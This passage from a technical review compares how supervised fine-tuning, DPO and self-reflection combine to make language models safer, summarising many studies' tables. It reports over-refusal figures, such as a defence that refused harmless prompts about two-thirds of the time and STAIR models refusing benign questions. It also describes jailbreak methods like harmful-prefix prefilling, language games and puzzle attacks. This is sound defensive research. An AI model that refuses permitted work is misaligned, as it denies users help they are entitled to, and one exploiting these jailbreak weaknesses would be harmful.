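Phan and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and Meta's instruction-tuned version, each with and without reflection. Meta used SFT and DPO to make its Llama 3 chat models safer, but the whole training package also teaches general skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate safety training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers when checks continue to the end of each answer. The last column gives the share of each model's unsafe answers that reflection removed.

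| Test | Base | Instruct | Base, reflection | Instruct, reflection | Removed (base, instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HExPHI | 89.4 | 77.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 94%, 92% |
| Trivial Jailbreak | 79.3 | 49.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 97%, 100% |
| StrongREJECT | 87.8 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 90%, 95% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 90.3 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 70%, 100% |
| AdvBench | 96.2 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 0.5 | 83%, 39% |
| Language game | 99.6 | 88.6 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 99%, 48% |

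The main result comes from HExPHI, where the attacker supplies a harmful opening to the model's answer. Without reflection, the instruct model was 12 points safer than the base model. With reflection, this advantage disappeared, so the two gains overlap when measured in percentage points. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for the base model, 89.7% and 5.6%.) Some overlap was unavoidable, because fully additive gains would require a failure rate of −6.5%. Reflection removed nearly the same fraction of failures from both models, which suggests that training had little effect on how well the check and repair worked here.

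Training still mattered on requests without a harmful opening. On AdvBench, the instruct model without reflection was far safer than the base model with it. More checks barely helped the base model, which gave harmful answers 16.8% of the time with one check and 16.2% with checks throughout, presumably because it judged the remaining answers harmless each time. On StrongREJECT and SimpleSafetyTests, training and reflection together did better than either alone and slightly better than the proportional prediction, though only a few percentage points of harm were left to remove.

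Training and reflection conflict on the language-game attack, which wraps a harmful request in a game. Training made the model 11 points safer without reflection but 45 points less safe with it. One possible explanation is that the instruct model follows the game's rules well enough to write a disguised harmful answer, which its own check then fails to flag. The experiment didn't test this, though Phan and colleagues note that the method can only catch content the model classifies as harmful.

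However, their plots show that the instruct model separates harmful from harmless text more sharply than the base model does. Training may therefore improve the check on familiar text but leave it weak on disguised text.

### A comparison that stops short of the combination

Phan and colleagues also compared reflection with two safety-tuned models. One is NemoGuard, which Nvidia built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT. The other is Egida-DPO, built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. These are the average attack success rates over eight kinds of jailbreak, calculated from the individual results:

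| Starting model | No addition | Safety tuning | Reflection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.1% | 59.8% (SFT) | 18.5% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 47.7% | 45.5% (DPO) | 9.2% | not tested |

Reflection clearly did better than either tuned model, but Phan and colleagues never tested it on the tuned models themselves. That test would have needed no further training, only more generation with models they had already loaded.

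NemoGuard is also a poor example of safety SFT because it is a classifier, fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe, not to refuse harmful requests. The same paper uses it elsewhere as an external guard. Egida-DPO is a fairer comparison, but its extra DPO lowered the average by only 2 points, so even a complete test might have found little effect from DPO to combine with that of reflection.

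The reported results also don't show whether self-reflection causes over-refusal. Performance hardly changed on harmless tasks, but these were summaries, school mathematics and exam questions. None resembled "How can I kill weeds?", the kind of question that a harmfulness check is most likely to misjudge. Some of the remaining "violations" weren't harmful either. They included an answer to a question about legal ways to use tax shelters, which GPT-4o also answered.

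### Critiquing a finished draft

Early work on draft revision suggested that its benefit depends on how well the model criticises its own drafts. *Break the Breakout* (2024) reports that models without safety training could match the safety-trained Llama-2-7b-chat after enough rounds of revision. It also warns that such models may overlook harm in their own answers because the answers do what the user asked.

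In *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024), self-critique lowered the attack success rate from 91% to 79% in Mistral-7B and from 70% to 10% in the larger Mixtral-8x7B. When an external critic model reviewed Mistral-7B's answers instead, the rate fell to 54%. The paper then merges the critic's weights into Mistral-7B. Merging alone lowered the rate only from 91% to 88%, but merging and self-critique together lowered it to 21%. If the two effects had simply added up, the rate would have been 76%, so the interaction is −55 points, a very strong synergy. In terms of the formula above, merging hardly changed $p$ but greatly improved the check, the repair or both. Merging is neither SFT nor DPO, but the result shows that a change to the weights that does little alone can make reflection much more effective.

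A more recent method applies self-critique to any written set of principles. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, have a model go through four steps:

1. The model drafts an answer with the principles in its prompt.
2. It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any score is below 3, it writes a critique.
4. It then revises the draft using the critique.

The first draft already uses the principles, so the comparison isolates the effect of checking and revising. The table shows the percentage of ratings that counted as violations before and after revision, for two sets of principles with 500 prompts each. GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with human raters on whether an answer violated a principle 81% of the time for the first set and 89% for the second.

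| Model | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7 → 3.5 | 10.4 → 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3 → 13.3 | 16.9 → 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0 → 2.9 | 13.8 → 7.7 |

Violations fell in all six cases, by between 27% and 81%. But most of these principles have little to do with safety. Bell and colleagues deliberately chose principles that ordinary training doesn't cover, such as using gentle humour, a poetic framing or a reference to US history. One even prohibits refusing questions outright.

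A further test with GPT-4.1-mini used the standard principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Across 500 prompts and three principles, there were four violations in the first drafts (0.267%) and three after Reflect (0.200%). The model's earlier training had left almost nothing to correct, and a difference of one violation could easily be chance.

### Training a model on its own revisions

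Reflect also produces training data. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini with SFT on 1,664 revised answers, and separately with DPO on 1,364 pairs in which the revised answer was preferred to the first draft. They then tested the models without the principles in the prompt. On the 1-to-5 scale, the original model averaged 1.68, the DPO model 1.70 and the SFT model 4.60.

SFT's apparently decisive win may reflect the very different settings of the two runs. The SFT run used three passes through its data and a learning-rate multiplier of 2, while the DPO run used two passes and a multiplier of 0.1. The batch sizes imply about 1,660 weight updates for SFT and 680 for DPO. The multipliers may apply to different default rates, so the true gap in learning rate is uncertain, but the DPO model may have changed very little during training.

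The pairs also carried little information about the principles, because the model had been given the principles when it wrote the rejected drafts. On the test prompts, drafts written this way averaged 4.55, against 4.65 for revised answers. DPO therefore trained the model on the difference between two answers that both followed the principles fairly well, whereas SFT simply trained it to copy the better one.

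The high SFT score also provides little evidence about reflection. Putting the principles in the prompt alone raised the average from 1.68 to 4.55, and checking and revising added only 0.10. The SFT model mostly learned to follow the principles without seeing them. SFT on the first drafts might have worked almost as well, though Bell and colleagues don't report that comparison.

The paper on Reflect reports that running it on the fine-tuned models can reduce quality compared with running it on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. It suggests that the fine-tuned models learned the outward form of a good answer, for example by mentioning principles by name. A poor answer in that form could pass the model's own check, so the critique and revision would never start. The paper adds that nearly good answers may also be harder to critique.

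This would be a case where SFT lowers both $p$ and $c$. It is the most direct evidence that SFT can interfere with self-reflection, but it is thin. Bell and colleagues give no scores for the combination in the main text or the appendices, so we don't know how large the loss is. The explanation is also untested. One test would be to have an outside judge rate the answers that passed the self-check, before and after fine-tuning.

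If the self-check is the weak point, an external check might avoid the problem, but this is also uncertain. In the Arabic experiments, the external guard increased refusals of harmful prompts before SFT but reduced them in most models after SFT.

### Reflection or just another attempt?

Going back and trying again might help even without reflection, because a second random attempt may be safer. Two experiments separate the effect of retrying from the effect of reflection. Both use a trained classifier to detect harm, so the model uses reflection only to repair its answer, not to check it for harm.

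*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the latest 40 tokens of an answer in a buffer while a guard model checks the text. If the guard finds harm, the software deletes the buffered tokens and the model tries again, up to five times. In the full method, before retrying, the model writes a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", which becomes part of the answer.

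They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Quality is the rate at which a judge preferred the answers to GPT-4o's.

| After the software deletes the buffer | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sample again | 10.06% | 58.3 |
| Add the opening phrase only | 6.09% | 55.2 |
| Ask for self-criticism, no set phrase | 5.79% | 54.7 |
| Ask for self-criticism with the phrase | 4.53% | 56.0 |

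Without any defence, the rate in the pilot study was 12.28%. Sampling again therefore removed only about 2 points, and reflection removed another 5.5. But the fixed phrase alone accounts for 4 of those 5.5 points, even though the model didn't analyse anything before it appeared. Much of the benefit may come from these few words, because an apology makes a refusal a more likely continuation, just as a harmful opening makes compliance more likely.

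By the usual calculation, the effects of the phrase and the instruction overlap, although Hu and colleagues describe the two as having a "powerful synergistic effect". The actual rate with both was higher than either the additive prediction of 1.8% or the proportional prediction of 3.5%.

The harm figures are probably too low. The same classifier triggers the retries and judges the final answers, so a harmful answer that it mislabels as safe ends the retries and also counts as safe in the results. A separate judge would give a better estimate.

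*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the safeguard into speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one propose text for it to check. A small added network uses the large model's internal state to score each proposed segment for safety. If the score is too low, the software goes back one segment and inserts a reflection prompt, which tells the model to check whether the text is harmful and to refuse if it is. The small model then writes 20 candidate segments, and the software keeps the one with the best safety score.

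The table gives attack success over seven kinds of jailbreak, followed by over-refusal on XSTest, both in per cent.

| Version | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65 / 1 | 51 / 5 |
| 20 candidates, no reflection | 44 / 6 | 45 / 7 |
| Reflection, one candidate | 27 / 8 | 16 / 11 |
| Reflection and 20 candidates | 7 / 10 | 7 / 12 |
| Refuse at the first alarm | 1 / 73 | 2 / 64 |

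Reflection was the more important part for both models, but it worked much better with several candidates, because only one of them has to be safe. If each candidate is independently safe with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $K$ candidates is safe is $1-(1-q)^K$. If reflection raises $q$ from 5% to 20%, a single candidate is still safe only 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 is safe rises from 64% to 99%. The real gain is smaller because the candidates aren't independent and the safety score is sometimes wrong.

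The additive predictions for the two parts together are 6% for Qwen and 10% for DeepSeek, both close to the actual 7%. The proportional predictions, 18% and 14%, are much too high. But additive predictions don't always match this closely. When a larger model replaced the small one proposing text for Qwen, the additive prediction was −3% and the actual rate was 5%. The design also isn't a clean four-way comparison, because the undefended version never goes back a segment. A clean comparison would need a version that goes back and writes one new candidate without reflection.

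In the last row, the model refused at the first alarm instead of retrying. This nearly eliminated successful attacks, but because the check is noisy, it also blocked about two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Retrying with reflection lets a model recover from a false alarm, which keeps most of the safety gain and avoids most of the over-refusal. However, Xu and colleagues trained the safety network on 50 other prompts from XSTest, so over-refusal could be higher on less familiar questions.

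### What reflection costs

SFT and DPO require computation once, during training, but self-reflection adds computation when the model answers. With the first set of principles, Reflect used an average of 3,717 tokens per prompt, 5 times the 742 used for the first draft alone. With the standard principles, fewer drafts needed revision, so it used 591 tokens, 3.7 times the 159 for the first draft. An adapted version of an older method, Self-Refine, used 28 and 58 times as many tokens when it ran to completion.

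How much those extra tokens help depends heavily on how well the model already behaves. Over 500 prompts, Reflect used about 5,800 extra tokens for each violation it removed with the unusual principles. With the standard principles, it used about 216,000 extra tokens to remove one. Fully self-evaluating every answer is therefore an inefficient way to prevent harm for a safety-trained model that faces mostly ordinary prompts, although preventing even one answer may matter a great deal if that answer is dangerous enough.

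Methods that interrupt generation can save time by checking only when necessary. Phan and colleagues trained a small network to predict how many checks a prompt needs. With this network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 4,000 seconds on a set of harmless summaries, compared with 4,822 seconds with one fixed check per answer. Its attack success rate on prompts with a harmful opening was also slightly lower, at 8% instead of 10%. The method also needs no separate guard model, which at 8 billion parameters would roughly double the memory needed for a chat model of the same size.

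SafeSpec's reflection step ran 0.04 times per prompt on harmless reasoning tasks. The system was 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone, compared with 2.14 times for speculative decoding without the safeguard. Under attack, the step ran 3.8 times per prompt and the speed fell to 0.87 times that of the large model alone. CARE's main drawback is delay. Users wait for 40 tokens before the first text appears, and for about 57 in total on average. A larger buffer lowered the rate of harmful answers to about 1% at 120 tokens of waiting, but it also lowered quality.

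### The missing combinations

A full test of SFT, DPO and self-reflection needs the four models from the usual comparison, each with and without reflection, for a total of eight versions. None of these experiments includes all eight. The existing four-way comparisons pair reflection with Meta's whole training package or with merged critic weights, or they separate parts of the reflection step itself. Phan and colleagues report three of the four versions needed to test DPO and reflection, and Bell and colleagues describe SFT with reflection only in words.

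In *Reflect-Guard* (2026), Lin, You and colleagues come closer to separating the effects of SFT and reflection, but they tested a guard classifier. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to write a short analysis before its verdict. The resulting guard caught 29 harmful prompts, out of 754 in the test, that both the original guard and a guard trained with SFT alone had missed. It also flagged 109 harmless prompts that the original guard had handled correctly. Reflection might affect a chat model differently, because a chat model has to repair an answer as well as judge a prompt. Experiments on chat models that learn to reflect, such as *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), compare training stages but don't test each kind of training with and without reflection.

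The eight versions would be cheap to produce for anyone who already has the four models, since methods like Reflect and Progressive Self-Reflection need no training of the chat model. Each pair with and without reflection would also share the same weights, so differences between training runs couldn't distort the effect of reflection within a pair. The main statistical question would be whether reflection changes the interaction between SFT and DPO:

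$$I_3 = I_{\text{with reflection}} - I_{\text{without reflection}}$$

The three-way interaction between supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and self-reflection combines eight rates, so its estimate is less precise than that of a two-way interaction. With harmful-answer rates near 10% and 500 independent prompts for each version, its standard error is about 3.8 percentage points.

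## What does each stage add when self-reflection is trained in?

Developers can train a model to check its own reasoning without special instructions. They usually start with SFT on examples of reasoning about whether a request is harmful, which teaches the model the format. They then use DPO or reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that ends in a good answer. Some systems also search through several candidate answers before replying.

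SFT usually brings the largest safety gain, and the later stages add smaller but clear gains. An exception is training a model to discard an unsafe start to its response, where SFT alone achieved little. Better-controlled experiments suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can produce much of the gain that researchers attribute to reflection.

### SFT taught the reset, but DPO made it common

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B to abandon unsafe answers. The model writes a special reset token and starts again, and the user sees only the text after the token.

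Each SFT example contains a harmful request and the opening of an unsafe answer, and the model learns to continue with a reset and a safe answer. The unsafe opening doesn't count towards the loss. DPO uses two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the preferred response is an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the complete unsafe answer. In the second, which discourages needless resets, the preferred response is a safe answer without a reset, and the rejected response starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe.

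The group also trained models on the same conversations without resets. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts.

| Training data | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, SFT and DPO | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without resets | 10.6 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| With resets | 9.0 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

Ordinary DPO changed almost nothing, and adding resets to SFT changed little. If these two effects had simply added up, the models trained with resets in both stages would have scored 9.2% and 4.7%. They did about 3 points better, with standard errors of 1.8 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama, so the synergy is clear only for Llama. This comparison also can't show what DPO itself contributes, because the preference pairs changed too. Testing ordinary SFT followed by DPO with resets would help separate the two.

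The late improvement came from the models resetting more often. After SFT, Gemma reset on 2.4% of the test prompts and Llama on 0.2%. After DPO, they reset on 60.6% and 49.9%. The models always chose the most likely next token, so SFT may have made resets much more likely without making them the top choice.

Many of Llama's resets were probably unnecessary, since the model trained without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the prompts. On these prompts, resets delayed the first visible text by about a second. When Zhang and colleagues strongly suppressed the reset token, the share of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, still lower than for the model trained without resets. DPO with resets therefore seems to have made the first attempts safer as well.

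### STAIR, stage by stage

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has more stages than the other methods in this section. It started with chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. For the SFT stage, GPT-4o rewrote 20,000 answers, half of them about safety, each as a series of titled reasoning steps and a final answer.

The model then produces its own preference data by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and uses their outcomes to value earlier choices. From a partial line of reasoning, the model writes several possible next steps and continues some of them to a final answer. It then rates that answer for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$, each between −1 and 1. The reward is

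$$R = S \cdot H + 2S = S\,(H + 2)$$

Since $H + 2$ is always positive, every safe answer gets a higher reward than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer but lowers that of an unsafe one. For example, a refusal with $S = 0.9$ and $H = -0.5$ gets 1.35, and a safe, useful answer with the same $S$ and $H = 0.8$ gets 2.52. Detailed harmful instructions with $S = -0.8$ and $H = 0.9$ get −2.32.

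The search passes these rewards back to the steps that led to them. Each preference pair contains two possible next steps after the same earlier reasoning, so DPO can target the point where the reasoning went wrong. The group ran three rounds of DPO and generated new pairs with the latest model before each round.

The table gives Llama's result first and Qwen's second. StrongREJECT is a safety score out of 100, averaged over two jailbreak methods. WildChat is the percentage of toxic prompts refused, and AlpacaEval is the percentage of wins against GPT-4 on general requests.

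| Stage | StrongREJECT | WildChat | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.5 / 38.1 | 47.9 / 47.5 | 25.6 / 20.1 |
| SFT | 65.4 / 73.6 | 50.7 / 62.6 | 31.2 / 20.3 |
| DPO, round 1 | 69.6 / 76.1 | 58.0 / 65.2 | 34.5 / 23.3 |
| DPO, round 2 | 79.7 / 81.4 | 69.0 / 67.9 | 36.2 / 24.9 |
| DPO, round 3 | 88.0 / 84.9 | 69.9 / 80.6 | 38.7 / 26.3 |

SFT brought by far the largest gain on StrongREJECT. The three DPO rounds then added 4.2, 10.2 and 8.3 points for Llama and 2.5, 5.3 and 3.5 for Qwen, so the gains did not shrink steadily. Each round closed a larger share of Llama's remaining gap to a perfect score (12%, 33% and then 41%). Helpfulness also rose at every stage, although SFT barely changed it for Qwen.

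Jailbreak prompts entered the training data only in the second and third rounds, which confounds the comparison between rounds. Other experiments with Llama suggest that these prompts don't fully explain the improvement. A single round of DPO on the prompts from all three rounds reached only 73.4, compared with 88.0 for three rounds. Training for three times as long on the first round's data gave 67.5, slightly below the 69.6 from normal training. Fresh preference pairs from an improved model therefore seem to help more than extra passes over the same data.

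The group also checked whether more SFT could replace DPO. Starting from the SFT model, they trained with each method on the same number of examples from the same search trees. More SFT on complete answers lowered Llama's StrongREJECT score from 65.4 to 62.2, while DPO raised it to 66.6 on complete answers and 69.6 on single steps. The differences are small and come from single training runs, but they suggest that DPO's preference comparisons helped, not just the extra training.

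The last stage uses more computation when answering. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the search trees to score complete or partial reasoning. In best-of-N, the system writes several complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Beam search keeps the most promising partial answers after each step. Both methods raised StrongREJECT scores by about 6 points and AlpacaEval scores by more than 3. Beam search raised Llama's StrongREJECT score to 93.9, closing about half of the gap left after three rounds of DPO. Choosing the best of eight answers requires about eight times as much generation as writing one.

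These safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they can't detect over-refusal. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested STAIR models on the harmless prompts in XSTest. Over-refusal rose from 6.3% in the original chat model to 23.9% with STAIR for Llama, and from 9.0% to 28.9% for Qwen. The STAIR Qwen model refused to explain the easiest way to leave a job, but answered when the researchers removed the word "easiest". Part of STAIR's safety gain may therefore be a general tendency to refuse. Mou and colleagues tested only finished models, so we don't know which stage caused the increase in over-refusal. They were also comparing STAIR with a method of their own.

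### Does DPO help more after training on reasoning?

Mou and colleagues attribute STAIR's over-refusal to strict step-by-step reasoning without self-reflection. Their method, SaRO, starts with SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o that uses words like "wait" and "but" to reconsider earlier steps. It then runs DPO in two parts. The first trains the model to prefer reasoning that ends in a safe answer over reasoning that ends in an unsafe one. For the second, GPT-4o adds a reflection after each step of unsafe reasoning, and training favours the versions in which the reflection comes earlier. The training data contain no jailbreak prompts.

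The table shows, for two base models, the average attack success rate over four tests and then the over-refusal rate, both in per cent. "Plain" training uses ordinary answers without written reasoning.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 25.2 | 41.9 / 5.0 |
| Plain safety SFT | 50.5 / 14.6 | 40.0 / 9.6 |
| Plain safety SFT and DPO | 42.5 / 8.9 | 36.6 / 8.3 |
| Reflective SFT | 29.7 / 7.8 | 29.2 / 3.7 |
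| Reflective SFT and first part of DPO | 23.2 / 6.7 | 21.9 / 4.4 |
| Reflective SFT and both parts of DPO | 17.6 / 7.4 | 14.0 / 5.2 |

In Mou and colleagues' results for Llama, reflective SFT accounts for 44 of the 56 points of safety improvement. This contradicts their claim that reflective SFT gave limited safety gains and that DPO produced most of the improvement. For Qwen, SFT contributed 13 points and DPO 15. On two of the four tests, SFT alone made Qwen slightly less safe than the base model.

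DPO did more for the reflective models than for the plain ones. It removed 41% of the remaining failures in the reflective Llama model, compared with 16% in the plain one, and 52% compared with 9% for Qwen. But only the reflective models received the second part of DPO. With the first part alone, the interaction between reflective reasoning and DPO is +1.5 points for Llama and −3.8 for Qwen, so there is no consistent synergy. The stronger effect of the full method may come from the extra preference pairs.

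The added safety also comes with more tokens per answer. On general prompts, the full reflective Llama model averaged 422, compared with 135 for the plain model after DPO. Training on the shortest of five reasoning samples reduced the average to 232, but raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 13.8% to 18.7%.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with four base models. All the safety SFT used the same 20,000 examples, 4,000 of them about safety, and in one version GPT-4o had added written reasoning. The table gives the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, averaged over the undisguised requests and 20 ways of disguising them. The last column is the proportional prediction for reasoning and DPO together.

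| Model | Plain SFT | Plain SFT and DPO | Reasoning SFT | Reasoning SFT and weighted DPO | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The actual rates are close to the predictions, so DPO removed roughly the same share of failures with or without reasoning. The match may be partly luck, since the plain and reasoning versions used different preference pairs and different forms of DPO.

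### Weighting the reasoning and the answer separately

Hu and colleagues developed their weighted form of DPO after finding that in about 15% of failures, the model either reasoned correctly but gave an unsafe answer, or reasoned badly but gave a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the reasoning and the answer as a single unit, so it can't direct the correction at the faulty part.

In weighted DPO, the model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning, the final answer and the whole text. The whole-text scores decide which responses form a pair. If $d_r$ and $d_a$ are the differences in harmfulness between the two responses' reasoning and between their final answers, the loss is

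$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{d_r}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_r + \frac{d_a}{d_r + d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the reasoning tokens alone, and $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the loss on the final-answer tokens. If the reasoning differs by 0.1 and the answers by 0.7, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.125 and the answer 0.875. The group multiplied both weights by 0.2 to make training more stable.

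To isolate the effect of the weighting, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary and weighted DPO on the same pairs. After reasoning SFT alone, the attack success rate was 5.4%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 1.8% and weighted DPO to 0.8%, so ordinary DPO provides more than three-quarters of the total reduction. About four-fifths of the difference between the two DPO methods comes from requests in code or cipher, one group of four disguises. On other prompts, the rates were 1.2% with ordinary DPO and 1.0% with weighted DPO.

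The weights for the reasoning may also be unreliable. When Hu and colleagues reworded the instructions to GPT-4o, its new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.91 for final answers but only 0.58 for reasoning.

Weighted DPO seems to preserve general knowledge better than plain DPO in Mistral. Plain DPO after plain SFT lowered that model's MMLU score from 48.32% to 41.45%, while weighted DPO after reasoning SFT lowered it only from 55.39% to 54.70%. But the figures for plain DPO on Mistral, including the spread across subjects, are identical to those for Llama-2-7B, so they may be a copying error. In the three Llama models, plain DPO lowered the score by between 1.4 and 2.5 points. Weighted DPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by 3.1 points, so it doesn't always preserve general knowledge better.

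### Reinforcement learning in place of DPO

DPO trains a model on fixed preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores the text the model writes during training. Reinforcement learning suits reflection because the model can practise recovering from its own mistakes.

In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist indirect jailbreaks, which hide a harmful request inside a task like a word puzzle. For SFT, they cut the model's own answers at a random point and had GPT-5 write a reflection on the text so far. The model then learned to continue from that reflection to a safe answer. The reinforcement learning stage gave a reward of 1 for a harmless final answer and 0 for a harmful one. A reflection added 0.3 to the reward if the final answer was harmless and subtracted 0.3 if it was harmful.

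In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) adapt the reset token so that the model deletes only the last few tokens instead of the whole answer. They build the SFT data by inserting a harmful passage partway through safe answers. During reinforcement learning, a safe answer without deletions and a successful correction each receive a reward of +1. An unnecessary deletion receives −0.5, a failed correction −0.2, and a harmful answer with no attempted correction −1.

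Both groups tested all four combinations of SFT and reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers. The backtracking results are averages over five Gemma and Llama models, and the REFLECTOR results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DRA is a puzzle attack.

| Test | Neither | RL only | SFT only | Both | Additive prediction | Proportional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
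| Backtracking, harmful requests | 26.4 | 23.8 | 15.2 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 13.7 |
| Backtracking, harmful text inserted mid-answer | 74.4 | 65.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | −4.8 | 4.0 |
| REFLECTOR, WildChat | 61.5 | 23.2 | 27.6 | 18.8 | −10.7 | 10.4 |
| REFLECTOR, GCG | 21.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 | 4.3 |
| REFLECTOR, DRA | 90.0 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 7.7 | −66.0 | 1.6 |

For backtracking, the two stages worked far better together on ordinary harmful requests in all five models. Against harmful text in the middle of an answer, SFT produced all the improvement, probably because its training data closely resembled the attack. In REFLECTOR, the gains from the two stages overlapped on all three tests.

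The design of the RL-only models probably explains much of this contrast. Sel and colleagues removed the rewards for backtracking from their RL-only model, so it had no chance to learn to backtrack. Ma and colleagues described the reflection format in the prompt and rewarded its use, so their model could learn to reflect without SFT.

Ma and colleagues regard SFT as essential preparation for reinforcement learning, but their results support this more for general ability than for safety. On AdvGLUE, which tests models on language tasks with deliberately altered wording, the original model scored 58.3%. It scored 54.2% after reinforcement learning alone, 59.6% after SFT alone and 68.3% after both, almost 13 points above the additive prediction. Reinforcement learning also shortened the reflective model's answers. On harmful prompts, answers averaged 296 tokens before training, 392 after SFT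 and 303 after both stages.

The evidence for the reflection bonus is weaker. Without the bonus, the model resisted 83.7% of DRA attacks instead of 92.3%. But three of the five scores reported for this version match those for SFT alone to two decimal places, which is unlikely for two different models.

### Reflection or ordinary fine-tuning?

Training a model to reflect also exposes it to new prompts and correct responses, so isolating the effect of reflection requires a second model trained on the same prompts with plain answers. Lin and colleagues did this with their safety classifier, Reflect-Guard. They compared five versions, three of which they fine-tuned on the same 1,000 prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

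| Version | F1 | Disguised harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.770 | 51.3% |
| Prompted to reflect, no training | 0.761 | 48.7% |
| SFT on labels only | 0.860 | 84.5% |
| SFT on reflections written without the labels | 0.836 | 84.8% |
| SFT on reflections written with the labels | 0.842 | 92.1% |

SFT on labels alone produced 33 of the 41 points gained on disguised prompts, and the best F1 score overall. Full Reflect-Guard caught about 26 more disguised harmful prompts than the label-only version but wrongly flagged about 51 more disguised harmless ones. On undisguised prompts, it flagged less readily and caught about 18 fewer harmful ones. Lin and colleagues reasonably conclude that reflection did more than make the classifier uniformly stricter.

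However, the extra gain on disguised prompts appeared only when the teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, knew the correct label before writing the reflection. Reflections written without the label were no better than labels alone. Lin and colleagues call the benefit of giving the teacher the labels small, which is true for F1 but not for disguised prompts. Each version also had only one training run.

The same control gives mixed results for chat models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, plain safety SFT accounted for about 89% of the improvement from reasoning SFT in the two Llama 3 models, but only 45% in Llama-2-7B and 32% in Mistral. Written reasoning can therefore add a lot, mainly where plain SFT works poorly.

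REFLECTOR has no such control. Against DRA, the untrained Llama model gave harmless answers 10.0% of the time. Ordinary safety SFT raised this to 12.5%, DPO to 13.3% and a prompt asking for self-critique to 15.0%, while reflective SFT reached 88.2%. But the reflective model was trained on 1,500 DRA prompts, while the ordinary SFT and DPO models were trained on standard safety data. SFT on those 1,500 prompts with plain refusals might have produced much of the same gain. Ma and colleagues did show that the defence carries over between attacks, since reflective training on a different indirect attack works almost as well against DRA (90.6% after both stages). But a model trained on plain refusals might show the same transfer.

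Another way to measure what reflection adds is to switch it off after training. When Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens, harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning alone. Their model relied on making corrections, perhaps because it received the same reward for a corrected answer as for a clean one. Hu and colleagues tried to make a model skip its reasoning by changing the end of the prompt, and the attack success rate rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. In REFLECTOR, blocking the token that marks a reflection lowered the defence against DRA by less than 2 points, but the model could still reflect without the marker.

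## Do the combined gains survive jailbreaks and later fine-tuning?

The combined gains from SFT and DPO only partly survive jailbreaks and later fine-tuning. Both methods may mainly change how an answer begins, so using both may add little protection against attacks that get past the opening words. Later fine-tuning can weaken safety even when all the new examples are harmless. Extra training helps most when it covers situations that earlier training left out.

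### Safety in the opening tokens

Safety-trained models tend to begin their refusals with the same few phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

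They then started the answers of both models' base versions, which had no safety training, with refusal openings. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such openings likely.

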